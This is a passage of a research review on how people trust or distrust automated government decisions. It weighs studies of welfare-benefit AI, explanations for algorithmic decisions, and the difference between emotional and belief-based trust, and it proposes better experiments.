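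Even a real conviction need not be emotional, since a judge might calmly hold that only a human being may send another to prison. According to Inzlicht's introduction to her later essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello agrees that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable and then asks whether it actually is. The study therefore gives a rough upper limit on principled opposition to particular uses, but no estimate of how much distrust comes from feeling.

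### People who depend on the decision

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI in welfare benefit decisions. In their first study, 987 Americans compared a public servant who would take eight weeks to process a claim with an AI program that would be one to six weeks faster but would make 5% to 30% more wrongful refusals. Participants rated their preference for each of the 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

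Some participants answered for themselves, and others guessed how people in the opposite position would answer. On average, Americans answering for themselves accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week cut from the wait. In the British study, 1,462 people considered claims for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Those answering for themselves accepted 5 points more for each week cut.

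Benefit recipients were less willing than other people to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. The Max Planck Society's press release *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) calls this "a clear divide", which is too strong. When the AI was as fast and accurate as the public servant, British answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points. If answers follow a bell curve with roughly that spread in both groups, a randomly chosen recipient would be more averse to the AI than a randomly chosen non-recipient only about 56% of the time.

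People's mistakes about this gap matter more than the gap itself. Non-recipients in the United States overestimated recipients' willingness to let the AI decide by 6.4 points, almost the same as the real gap between the groups. In effect, they guessed that recipients felt as they did. In Britain, non-recipients' guesses were still 4.2 points too high, although Dong and colleagues paid them for accuracy. British recipients judged non-recipients' views almost perfectly. Most officials who design a benefits model, or write the letters that explain it, are not on benefits and could easily make the same mistake as the non-recipients.

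In the British study, Dong and colleagues also tested a remedy by telling some participants that a claimant could appeal to a public servant if the AI refused her claim. Participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on whether they preferred the AI (estimate 0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07). The press release again gives a more favourable account, stating that the information slightly increased trust. A line of text about a hypothetical appeal is a weak test, however. People might feel quite differently about the office after winning a real appeal, or worse after waiting months for a hearing.

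Recipients may be warier because they are afraid, because they have had bad experiences, or simply because they lose the rent money if the AI gets it wrong. If the risk of harm were the only reason, recipients should care more than others about wrongful refusals. In a third study, 800 Americans, half of them recipients, chose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and accuracy. Recipients gave accuracy about 9% less weight than non-recipients did, and speed about 51% less. The result for speed is surprising, since recipients are the ones who have to wait. Careless answers can't easily explain these differences, because carelessness should have reduced both weights by a similar proportion. Dong and colleagues suggest that recipients may care about other things that non-recipients fail to recognise. These might include being able to talk to someone or not being treated as a suspect,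 but participants could choose only between different speeds and error rates, so the study couldn't test this.

Experience could plausibly explain people's distrust, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In the international survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that 43% of people had experienced or witnessed negative outcomes from AI, so many people's worry may have a real basis. Yet British non-recipients who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew recipients, were no better than other non-recipients at predicting what recipients wanted. This is some evidence against the idea that experience of the benefits system teaches people something lasting, but it is weak because predicting other people's views is a different task from forming one's own.

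Dong and colleagues did not measure fear or anger, but the attitudes they did measure seem fairly responsive to reasons. Both recipients and non-recipients became less willing to use the AI as wrongful refusals rose, and more willing as waiting times fell. The researchers also looked for subgroups with distinct patterns of answers but found no clear set, so no separate group that rejects AI regardless of the numbers stood out. The format may have encouraged this responsiveness, since people who have just read 36 pairs of numbers will probably start weighing them. When speed and accuracy were equal, the average British answer was 45.4, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. That slight preference could reflect a feeling about machines, or a belief that a public servant will listen to a good excuse.

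British participants also rated how each version of the AI would affect their trust in the government. The more they disliked a version, the more trust they expected to lose, with correlations of 0.77 among recipients and 0.84 among others. They answered the two questions about each version back to back, which probably raised the correlations. Still, people evidently hold the government responsible for its choice of program, so reassurance about the program alone may not address everything they object to.

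### How a survey could tell feeling from belief

To distinguish affective from cognitive distrust, a survey needs a question about beliefs that mood is less likely to affect. Asking how many of every 100 people flagged by a welfare model have done nothing wrong is better than asking whether the model is "risky". Separate questions would cover how afraid or angry respondents feel when they imagine a letter from the welfare office, and whether the office has ever wronged them or someone close to them. Trust also needs its own question. Asking whether respondents would send the office their only copy of a document comes closer to measuring willingness to be vulnerable than asking whether they are "concerned".

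With those answers, a researcher could estimate something like

distrust = a + b × expected errors + c × fear or anger + d × past harm

A large c would suggest that feeling matters beyond the expected number of errors and past harm, but the estimate would be hard to trust. A single question measures beliefs imperfectly, and anger at the office usually reflects some of the beliefs the question missed, so c would include part of their influence. Fear can also inflate the respondent's estimate of errors, and b would then include some of the influence of feeling.

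The researcher would therefore have to change a belief and interview people again. She could give a random half of the respondents evidence about the error rate from a source they accept, then check whether they now expect fewer errors and whether their fear and distrust have fallen. Continued distrust among people who accept the new figure would be better evidence of affective distrust than anything in the existing polls. She would still need to ask whether they think the office cares what happens to them, because evidence about the error rate doesn't address that belief.

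People who say they would object even to a perfect model should be asked two more questions. The first is how likely they think it is that such a model could exist, because someone who answers "impossible" has probably not considered the hypothetical case. The second is whether they would also object if a human official ranked claimants by how suspicious they looked. Anyone who would is objecting to ranking claimants, and that objection should not be recorded as a fear of AI.

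## How much explanations raise trust in automated decisions

On average, people trust an automated system slightly more when someone explains it to them. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give only some participants an explanation, then ask everyone how much they trust the system. Most participants have no grievance, so these experiments test explanation under fairly easy conditions, yet the results still vary a lot.

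### The average effect

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. The estimate is 0.204 if every study measures the same underlying correlation (a fixed-effect model) and 0.196 if the true correlation can differ between studies (a random-effects model).

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other statistically accounts for. Squaring 0.196 gives about 0.04, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. This sounds negligible, but a small correlation can still matter in practice. Suppose it came from a single experiment in which half the participants received an explanation. The gap between the two groups' average trust, in standard deviations, would be

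d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.392 / 0.981 ≈ 0.40

If trust follows a bell curve both among people who get an explanation and among people who don't, a random person with an explanation would trust the system more than a random person without one about 61% of the time. If half of the people without an explanation trusted a welfare office enough to send it their only copy of a document, about 66% of those with an explanation would, a difference that an office with thousands of applicants would notice.

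Atf and Lewis call the link between explanations and trust "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in the text. Either word is defensible for the average, but the results differ widely between studies. They report an I² of 78%, which means that an estimated 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

The variance of the true correlations measures how big those real differences are, which I² does not. Atf and Lewis put that variance at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about 0.01 and 0.38. Explainability would then nearly always go with more trust, but the strength of the link would range from too weak to notice in some settings to about twice the average in others.

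The figure of 0.196 may overstate how much explanations raise trust. If a study asks people to rate both how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, those who like the system may rate it highly on both. It is also unclear how many studies the average is based on, because Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies but count 30 of them.

Weaker studies may also exaggerate how much explanations raise trust. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments on whether explanations help people who do a task with AI support. Adding explanations to the AI's output improved performance only a little, and studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains. These experiments measured performance rather than trust, but researchers who study trust face many of the same temptations.

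Atf and Lewis leave out the emotional side of trust, so we can also learn little from their average about someone who is frightened of the welfare office.

### Refused visas and suspected fraud

Explanations of government decisions seem to raise trust too. For *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen ran experiments with an imagined visa refusal, where officials have little discretion, and an imagined suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot.

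Grimmelikhuijsen distinguished two aspects of transparency. *Accessibility* is whether outsiders can access the algorithm, for instance because the government publishes it. *Explainability* is whether people can understand how the algorithm reached its result. Explainability had the larger effect on trust. This makes sense, because source code is of little use to a refused applicant.

The effect also partly extended to trust in the human decision-maker. This arguably matters more for the welfare applicant, because she is angry with the people at the office that lost her records. *Nudges affect the perceived trustworthiness* (2026) similarly reports that effective explanations can raise both affective trust in the government and cognitive trust in the algorithm. But Grimmelikhuijsen's effects were not robust across the two decisions, so an explanation that works for visas may not work for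 fraud investigations.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the research in China in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explainability raised trust there too. Unlike in the original, accessibility also mattered, and transparency had larger effects when officials had more discretion. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. This is fair for the research as a whole, but the finding on explainability was replicated.

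Accessibility mattered only in the replication, and a single replication in a different country isn't enough to establish why. Access can reassure people who will never read the code if they think somebody competent will. Chinese participants may have been more likely than Dutch participants to expect this, or the difference may come from the wording of the scenarios or from chance.

The larger effect under high discretion is mildly encouraging for welfare offices. An official who can choose how to act on a suspicion has more to explain than one who applies a fixed visa rule, so an explanation may resolve more doubts. It may also raise new ones, such as why the official chose to pursue this case.

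### Whether the content matters

The Dutch police have an online tool that assesses complaints of fraud, such as a web shop failing to deliver an order, and sometimes advises people not to file a report. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with a mock version of the tool. Every participant received the same recommendation, but the researchers varied the explanation that followed it. Participants then decided whether to file a report.

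The first experiment, with 717 people, compared three types of explanation. A *procedural* explanation described how the algorithm reached its recommendation, a *rationale* gave the reason for this particular recommendation, and a combined version did both. The second, with 1,005 people, tested whether it helped to also tell people specifically how to get the outcome they wanted. The published article, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), concludes that explanations in any form strengthened trust. Explanations also made people more likely to follow the recommendation, which is better evidence than a questionnaire alone, although the decision concerned only an imaginary purchase.

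Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may trust the recommendation more because they see the government making an effort to explain it, whatever the explanation contains. If so, explanations may be better suited to affective distrust than they seem. A table of log-odds contains almost no evidence that the city wishes an applicant well, but the fact that somebody took the trouble to write to her might be such evidence. (It would probably not impress a resident who already thinks that the city hires good writers to cover things up.)

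The suggestion holds only if the different explanations had similar effects, and the researchers' accounts differ on this. *Increasing trust in the police* (2021), an early news item from the ALGOPOL research project, reports that giving the reason for the specific decision had a substantial effect in the first experiment, while explaining the procedure had only a small one. The conference abstract from later that year reports limited variation between the types of explanation. If the news item is right, content matters, since a procedural explanation takes about as much effort to write as a reason does.

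Comparing real explanations with no explanation can't settle the question, because a real explanation provides both information and a sign of effort. A better experiment would vary the two separately:

| Message after the recommendation | Gives the reason | Shows effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A long, courteous message with no reason in it | No | Yes |
| A few automatic words, such as "Shop listed as trustworthy" | Yes | No |
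| A full, courteous explanation | Yes | Yes |

The second row is the missing control condition. The message might say that the police had considered the report with care, that they know how upsetting fraud can be, and that after a thorough assessment they advise against filing. It should be as long as the full explanation and equally pleasant to read. If trust depends on effort, this message should raise it about as much as the full explanation does, and the automatic words should have little effect. The automatic words should produce most of the increase if trust depends on content.

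The researchers would also need to ask participants how much effort they thought the police had made, because some people may find a long message with no reason in it more insulting than silence. Participants who get only advice not to report a crime may also find it rude, and their trust may fall below its usual level. An explanation would then mostly prevent a loss of trust. Real offices usually give some reason already, so they would gain less by improving it than these experiments suggest.

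Having to explain decisions might also raise trust by changing how they are made. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, a summary of Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis, describes a disciplinary function of transparency, in which organisations that have to give insight into their algorithms often improve them, which can indirectly create more trust. Experiments on wording can't detect this effect. In the police experiments, everyone received the same recommendation, so explanation could not improve it. A welfare office that has to justify adding 0.7 to someone's score for having several addresses might decide to stop doing it, and that could matter more to the applicant than any letter explaining the score.

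### When explanations do nothing or do harm

Some studies find no effect. For *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025), Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues asked 1,921 people from 20 countries how likely they were to trust and recommend algorithms in 12 imagined situations. Half were low-stakes, such as choosing a restaurant or sorting email, and half were high-stakes, such as hiring or deciding who gets medical care first. Each participant saw explanations in only the low-stakes or only the high-stakes situations. Explanations made no overall difference to trust.

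But these were poor explanations. The one for the hiring software was a single sentence saying that the algorithm used "clustering statistical techniques" and had shown high predictability in selecting candidates. A rejected candidate wouldn't learn from this why the software rejected her. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues accept that the jargon may explain the result. It is still a little surprising that the sentence didn't help, because it also said the algorithm was accurate.

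The one exception was in low-stakes situations, where people who knew more statistics trusted an algorithm less if the sentence was missing, perhaps because only people who know what clustering is find it reassuring. Based on the published coefficients, the difference was about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 5 for someone who answered every statistics question correctly.

In high-stakes situations, however, people who knew more statistics trusted algorithms less. This suggests that teaching the public how algorithms work may not win its trust, although the researchers only measured statistical knowledge and did not try to change it. The participants were also young (26 on average) and recruited through social media, so they may not resemble the people who deal with welfare offices.

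Better explanations can also fail to raise trust when people already have a view of the case. Selten and colleagues (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested a realistic mock system for predictive policing on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. The comparison with welfare applicants is loose, because officers use such a system and are not its targets. But an applicant also firmly believes she has done nothing wrong, and being flagged by a model contradicts that belief.

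Other people object to the system as a whole. The title of *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, comes from one participant's remark. Only one person said this, but the objection is coherent, because a clear explanation of how a biased system reached a result would describe its bias. This participant might be persuaded by evidence that the system treats groups equally, or might trust a different system.

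An explanation can even make people worse at judging a decision while making them more confident in their ability to judge it. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, and the University of Warwick. They showed 8,860 British adults five invented credit applications and told them that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for correct answers. They all saw the same applications but received different explanations.

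Some explanations listed the data available to the algorithm. Others identified the factors that mattered most, combined the two, or added the exact rule for deciding whether the applicant was creditworthy. Participants who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, but on average they were worse at judging the decisions.

Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. More text may make an error harder to spot. People who can see the rule may also check whether the algorithm followed it without asking whether the rule is good. The welfare applicant could easily spend ten minutes confirming that the numbers in her table of contributions add up to −0.7, and never ask why moving house should count against her.

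No explanation was best for everything. The list of available data helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but made them worse at noticing when it had used incorrect data. An applicant whose file the office has lost needs help noticing incorrect data. The study measured people's confidence in their own judgement rather than their trust in the lender, but it shows that people's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether they have understood the decision.

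### Decisions about the participants themselves

Nearly all of this evidence comes from imagined cases or from people judging a system they have no stake in. Someone who imagines a visa refusal doesn't have to cancel a trip to see her mother. She also knows only what the researcher has written about the case, so the explanation can't conflict with anything she knows. A welfare applicant who knows that the office lost her records will resent a letter that counts them as missing, but a survey participant would probably find the same letter reasonable.

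Participants have no history with the office and no future dealings with it to worry about, and they usually rate their trust within minutes. A researcher can ask them to imagine being angry, but people are not very good at imagining how others react to automated decisions. Dong and colleagues found this when they asked people who don't receive benefits to guess the views of people who do.

Results for the police tool give some idea of how far imagined and real cases can differ. ALGOPOL reports that 72% of the real users whom the tool advised not to file a report filed one anyway. In the experiment, 9.4% of participants who received a specific reason did so. The project presented the drop from 72% to 9.4% as the reduction that better explanations could achieve, and Nieuwenhuizen rewrote the real tool's messages to include specific reasons.

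But the two figures come from different people in different situations. The real users believed that a shop had cheated them, and they may have needed a police report to get their money back. The tool also already gave them explanations, though less specific ones. The fair comparison for the 9.4% is with participants in the same experiment who received no explanation. The gap between 9.4% and 72% combines the effect of a better explanation with the effect of having actually lost money, and the second effect could be much larger. Nieuwenhuizen said at the time that the coming months would show whether the explanations worked as well in practice.

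One small experiment did use real decisions. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 people on an online course who graded each other's essays and needed the grades to earn a certificate. They also graded their own essays, which showed what grade they expected. An algorithm combined the other students' grades and adjusted them for harsh or careless graders.

Kizilcec randomly varied what learners saw with their final grade. Some saw only a sentence giving the grade and saying that it came from their peers. Others also read a short account of the adjustment, which said that it corrected for graders' bias and accuracy. The rest read this account and saw the individual grades before and after adjustment. Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if their own grade was more than two points above the final one. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, was as follows:

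| What learners saw | Disappointed | Not disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among learners who saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others did. This gap disappeared among learners who also read about the procedure, but returned among those who were shown the individual grades as well. Averaged over all learners, the amount of information had no significant effect on trust, so a study that didn't measure disappointment would have missed this pattern. Such differences may partly explain why results vary so much across the studies that Atf and Lewis pooled.

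This result favors explaining decisions, because the explanation seems to have helped precisely the people with a complaint. Kizilcec connects it to the theory of procedural justice, which is that people can accept a bad result if they think the procedure was fair. Few learners can have followed the explanation's reference to "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", but they were also told that the adjustment corrected for easy and harsh graders, which someone with a disappointing grade would want to know.

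The reason the extra detail did harm is less clear. Kizilcec suggests that it confused people, who reported understanding less than those who read only about the procedure, or that it drew their attention back to the disappointing grade. The individual grades may also have given learners a good reason to trust the grading less. A learner who sees that one classmate gave her essay nine points and another gave it three has learned that the grading is erratic, and no statistical adjustment can fully make up for that.

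The experiment is too small to support strong conclusions. The six groups in the table averaged about 17 people each, and Kizilcec tested the gap in trust between disappointed and other learners but not the rise in trust among the disappointed. Part of the gap closed because the other learners trusted the system less after reading about the procedure (3.70 against 4.18), though that drop could be chance. The trust score was also an average of four answers, one of which was how well people understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score a little just by making people feel that they understood.

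A disappointing grade in an online course is also much less serious than a fraud investigation. A welfare office could run a more relevant test by randomly varying the letters it sends to people it has decided to investigate. Some would receive a bare notice, some an account of the process, and some the full table of contributions. After the investigation, independent researchers could interview them and record whether they had opened the office's later letters and sent the documents it asked for. The people the office cleared would be the most informative group, because they know they did not deserve the suspicion.

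## Experiments that measure belief and feeling separately

Most experiments on explanation measure trust with a single score, so a higher one could mean that people think better of the system, feel better about it, or both. To find out whether an explanation changes feelings, researchers have to measure beliefs and feelings separately. Few have tried, and most of them studied self-driving cars or image recognition rather than decisions about the participants.

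### Measuring two kinds of trust

Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, developed a questionnaire made up of 27 pairs of opposite adjectives. People mark where an AI system falls between the two words in each pair. Eighteen pairs measure cognitive trust and nine measure affective trust. Here are five of each:

| Cognitive trust | Affective trust |
|---|---|
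| Unreliable – reliable | Apathetic – empathetic |
| Incompetent – competent | Ignoring – caring |
| Opaque – transparent | Self-serving – altruistic |
| Dishonest – honest | Rude – cordial |
| Unfair – fair | Judgemental – open-minded |

To choose the pairs, Shang and colleagues had 151 Americans rate imagined assistants, some human and some AI, on 33 candidate pairs. They then used factor analysis to group answers that tended to rise and fall together. The answers formed two groups, one for each kind of trust. The researchers dropped six pairs that did not clearly belong to either group.

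The six omitted word pairs included malicious–benevolent, harmful–well-intentioned and insincere–sincere. A distrustful person seems especially likely to use such words, and D'Cruz's definition of distrust includes construing someone as malevolent. The questionnaire therefore separates belief from feeling partly by leaving out the judgements that mix the two most.

Even the remaining pairs don't divide neatly into beliefs and feelings. All nine affective pairs describe the system rather than the person rating it, and none mentions fear or anger. A welfare applicant who rates the city's model as apathetic and impersonal might be furious, or she might be describing a model that has no feelings. The opaque–transparent pair counts towards cognitive trust, so an explanation could raise that score directly, as it could through the question about understanding in Kizilcec's experiment.

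### What the overlap means

Cognitive and affective trust correlated at 0.78, so they share about 61% of their variation. If the scores jointly follow a bell curve, about 78% of people with above-average cognitive trust also have above-average affective trust.

The correlation was 0.78, short of the 1 that would have meant the questionnaire measured the same thing twice. It still makes sense to treat beliefs and feelings separately, because the two don't match for a sizeable minority of people. That minority could include an applicant who accepts the city's arithmetic but dreads its letters. The study's design probably raised the correlation, because the researchers wrote some assistants to seem trustworthy and others to seem untrustworthy, and people tend to give a thoroughly bad assistant low marks for everything. The correlation might be lower among people who all rate the same welfare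 office.

The overlap makes experiments harder to interpret. Suppose an explanation raises cognitive trust by 0.4 standard deviations, which is roughly the average effect of explanations on trust. If affective trust moves with it as it does across people, affective trust should rise by about 0.78 × 0.4 ≈ 0.31 standard deviations. A researcher who measured only affective trust might conclude that the explanation had worked directly on feelings, when it had changed a belief and the feeling had followed. An explanation that works only through beliefs won't help applicants whose feelings don't follow their beliefs, so the distinction matters even if the welfare office only wants people to be calmer.

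Warmth can change beliefs too. In a small follow-up, Shang and colleagues showed 44 people how two chatbots, one warm and one not, replied to a user who felt lonely. On seven-point scales, the warm chatbot scored 0.95 points higher for affective trust and 0.80 higher for cognitive trust. This looks like the affect heuristic, but a cold reply to a lonely person is arguably also incompetent, which could itself lower cognitive trust.

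In another follow-up, with 168 people, the researchers separately varied how much a chatbot's replies encouraged cognitive and affective trust. Warmer replies raised overall trust considerably when the chatbot gave people little reason for cognitive trust, but made little difference when it gave them plenty. If the same is true in public offices, warmth would matter most to applicants who doubt that the model works well. But people may have trusted the more competent chatbot so much that their ratings had little room to rise. The participants also had no grievance against the chatbot.

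### Self-driving cars that explain their actions

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment to test how an automated vehicle's explanations affect cognitive and affective trust. They planned to compare three timings for the explanations and to measure both kinds of trust with questions adapted from McAllister's. Their paper describes only the design, and none of the four papers that Zhang lists in *Explanation and Trust in Automated Vehicles* reports results from the experiment. *Understanding Explanation Content for Cognitive and Affective Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2025) addresses what the explanations should contain rather than their timing.

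Zhang reports that people in the group's driving simulator trusted the vehicle more when it explained an action before taking it, but they were no less anxious. So trust can perhaps rise while a feeling stays the same, though people in a simulator may not be very anxious to begin with.

In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared two styles of explanation. They showed 270 people short simulated videos from inside a self-driving car that was following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Each participant saw one of these situations in three versions. In one, the car stated only its status or decision. In another, it also gave the reason in neutral language (a *rational* explanation). In a third, it gave the same information and reason but added soothing, sympathetic words (an *affective*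 explanation).

Both kinds of explanation raised trust. On a five-point scale, the rational explanation lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points compared with no explanation, and the affective one lowered it by 0.34. The difference between these two reductions could be due to chance. Positive emotion rose by 0.19 points with the rational explanation and by 0.37 with the affective one, a statistically significant difference.

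The rise of 0.19 matters most here because it came from an explanation without any comforting words. The reason alone improved people's feelings about half as much as the reason and comfort together. This makes sense, because a passenger whose car suddenly brakes may be alarmed partly because she doesn't know what is happening. The welfare applicant, by contrast, knows why the model flagged her and is angry about the reason.

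Jin and colleagues used a single trust scale, so their results can't show which kind of trust increased. Neither explanation had a significant effect on people's intention to use a self-driving car, the study's closest measure of willingness to be vulnerable. But the researchers may have missed a real effect, because they analysed 810 ratings as if they came from 810 people, when 270 people had each rated all three versions. This mistake usually makes differences between the versions harder to detect.

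They also asked about pleasant feelings, whereas distrust involves unpleasant ones. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan and Abolarin, 2025), people rated how strongly they would expect to feel 19 emotions about automated vehicles. The answers formed four groups: hostility, confidence, anxiety and loneliness. The study did not test explanations, but researchers could use its list to check whether an explanation that calms anxious people also works on hostile ones.

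### Feelings about an image classifier

Bernardo and Seva (2023), in *Affective Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the Development of Trust*, did measure fear and anger. They asked 143 people to identify the plants and animals in 25 photos, with help from an AI that explained its suggestions. For each photo, participants rated their emotions about the explanation and their trust in the AI. The researchers also recorded whether people followed the AI's suggestions. They sorted the emotions into four groups:

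| Emotions | Link with trust | Link with following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interested, excited, surprised, pleased, amazed | 0.229 | 0.115 |
| Happy, confident, secure, proud, trusting | 0.192 | 0.043 (not significant) |
| Dismayed, afraid, angry, sad | −0.008 (not significant) | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Suspicious, concerned, confused, nervous, anxious | 0.013 (not significant) | −0.012 (not significant) |

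The coefficients are standardised, so people whose interest and surprise were one standard deviation higher trusted the AI 0.229 standard deviations more, with the other emotions held constant.

The table shows no link between trust and either fear or anger, probably because a tool for identifying plants makes hardly anyone afraid or angry, leaving too little of either emotion in the data to show an effect. Everyone received explanations, so the study can't show that explaining helped. People who already trusted the AI may have found its explanations more interesting. The link between the second group of emotions and trust is also partly circular, because that group includes "trusting".

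The number of participants is also uncertain. The publisher's abstract for *Affective Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the Development of Trust* gives it as 123, and some percentages in the paper are possible only with that number.

Bernardo and Seva's *Affective Design Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes a 202-participant experiment that did vary the explanations. Robotic wording made people more fearful and suspicious, while human-sounding wording had the opposite effect. Supplementary information made people less fearful. This is better evidence that an explanation can change unpleasant feelings, but those feelings were about the explanation or the AI people had just used, not about an old wrong.

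In *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Bernardo and Seva also checked whether the effects last by having 103 people do the same kind of task on three consecutive days. This time, participants rated how useful the explanations were too, which served as the cognitive measure, and the researchers combined all the emotions into one score. The unstandardised coefficient linking usefulness to trust fell from 2.429 on the first day to 0.681 on the third, while the one linking emotion to trust barely changed, from 1.657 to 1.806.

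In interviews, participants said they had studied the explanations on the first day to learn the AI's limits. By the third day they knew roughly what it could do, and judged an explanation more by how confident it made them feel. Someone who gets a monthly letter from the welfare office might also stop studying the reasons and notice mainly the tone. But an applicant has more incentive to keep reading than someone paid a few dollars to label photos, because each letter could affect her income.

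The evidence is too weak to support Bernardo and Seva's recommendation that designers of systems meant for longer use prioritize the emotional effect of explanations. Combining the emotions hides whether fear and interest behaved differently, and a stable correlation doesn't show that changing people's feelings would change their trust. The paper's five measures of statistical fit also match those of the earlier study of 143 people to three decimal places, although the participants and the model were different. This is probably a copying error, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact coefficients.

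### Low trust in the laboratory and distrust in public

These studies suggest that explanations can make people feel a little better about a system that is new to them, and both the information and the wording seem to contribute. They don't show that an explanation can remove fear or anger that someone already had. *Nudges affect the perceived trustworthiness* reports a rise in both kinds of trust, but that rise is hard to compare with these results because the study measured feelings about the government but beliefs about the algorithm.

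Any effect on feelings would probably have a smaller effect on behaviour. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports a survey that measured part of the chain from explanation to reliance. The indirect link from explainability to cognitive trust, through understanding, was 0.135. The link from cognitive trust to reliance, through how well people matched their trust to the system's abilities, was 0.378. Multiplying the two gives about 0.05 for the path from explainability to reliance. These are correlations from a single survey and don't establish causes. The model also left out affective trust, and if feelings were an extra step in the chain, the product would normally be smaller still.

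The main limit of these experiments, as of most experiments on explanation, is that few participants had a grievance against the system, and many had little reason to feel more than mild unease. In *How Do Consumers Trust and Accept AI Agents?*, pleasure predicted affective trust even more strongly than human-likeness did, so a low score may only mean that someone didn't enjoy using the product. Most people have no emotional bond with their tax software, but they don't resent it. Low affective trust in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence about affective distrust among the public.

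Angry people may also respond differently to the same words. According to research summarised in *Managing Anger* (2026), anger makes people less likely to see another person's point of view and more likely to interpret ambiguous behaviour as deliberately harmful. An applicant whose file the office has lost might read "we understand that this may be worrying" as mockery. Jin and colleagues themselves warn that emotional language can seem manipulative, patronising or insincere.

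Some researchers have begun to study how people's emotional state changes the effect of an explanation. Richter, Schütze and colleagues (2025) note in *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* that little is known about this. According to Paderborn University's *New paper at the World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), highly aroused people respond best to guided explanations. Paderborn University's *Between excitement and composure* reports a later finding that moderately aroused people scrutinise AI recommendations most critically. These findings suggest that the best way to explain a decision depends on how aroused the recipient is. But arousal includes pleasant excitement, so the findings may not apply to anger.

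A few studies have involved rejection. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* reports that researchers surveyed nearly 250 people after accepting or rejecting them in an online job-application exercise. The researchers advise employers not to tell applicants that AI is unbiased, because applicants won't believe the claim and may resent it. But the study measured how fair people thought the decision was, not how resentful they felt.

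INSEAD Knowledge's *How to appease your customers after your algorithm rejects them* describes the most realistic evidence, a field experiment with customers whom a company's algorithm had actually rejected. Every customer who received only the standard message contacted customer support. Those who were also told the purpose of the decision were 7.4% less likely to contact support, and staff closed their inquiries almost two hours sooner on average. The researchers infer that the explanation reduced negative emotions.

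That may be right, but they inferred the emotions from behaviour. About 93% of the customers who received the explanation still contacted support. The others may have felt calmer, or the message may have answered their question. Some may have decided that complaining was pointless, which would reduce inquiries without making anyone less angry.

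## Whether information can change an attitude based on feeling

Psychologists were studying whether facts can change attitudes that rest on feeling long before anyone tried to explain an AI system to the public. In a typical experiment, researchers give people an attitude that rests mainly on feeling or mainly on belief, or pick a topic on which they already have one. They then try to reverse it with an emotional or a factual message. An emotional message *matches* an attitude based on feeling, and a factual message matches one based on belief. The other pairings are *mismatched*. Emotional messages changed attitudes based on feeling more than factual ones did in some experiments, but factual messages did better in others, so facts are not useless against feelings.

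### Two opposite results

In 1990, the psychologist Kari Edwards led people to form attitudes toward things that were new to them, such as ideographs and tastes. For the ideographs, she created a feeling by flashing a smiling or scowling face too briefly for anyone to notice it. Some participants got the feeling before any information, and others got the information first, so that whichever came first became the main basis of the attitude. Edwards then tried to change the attitude with an opposite feeling or opposite information. Attitudes that had started with a feeling changed more in response to a feeling than to information, while those that had started with information changed about equally either way.

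Leandre Fabrigar and Richard Petty also found a matching effect in 1999. Some of their participants tasted a pleasant sample of a fictitious drink, while others read good things about it. An unpleasant sensation then damaged attitudes more, relative to unfavourable information, among the tasters than among the readers.

Millar and Millar published the opposite result in 1990, in the same journal volume as Edwards. In their studies, factual arguments changed emotional attitudes more than emotional arguments did, while emotional arguments worked better on attitudes based on beliefs.

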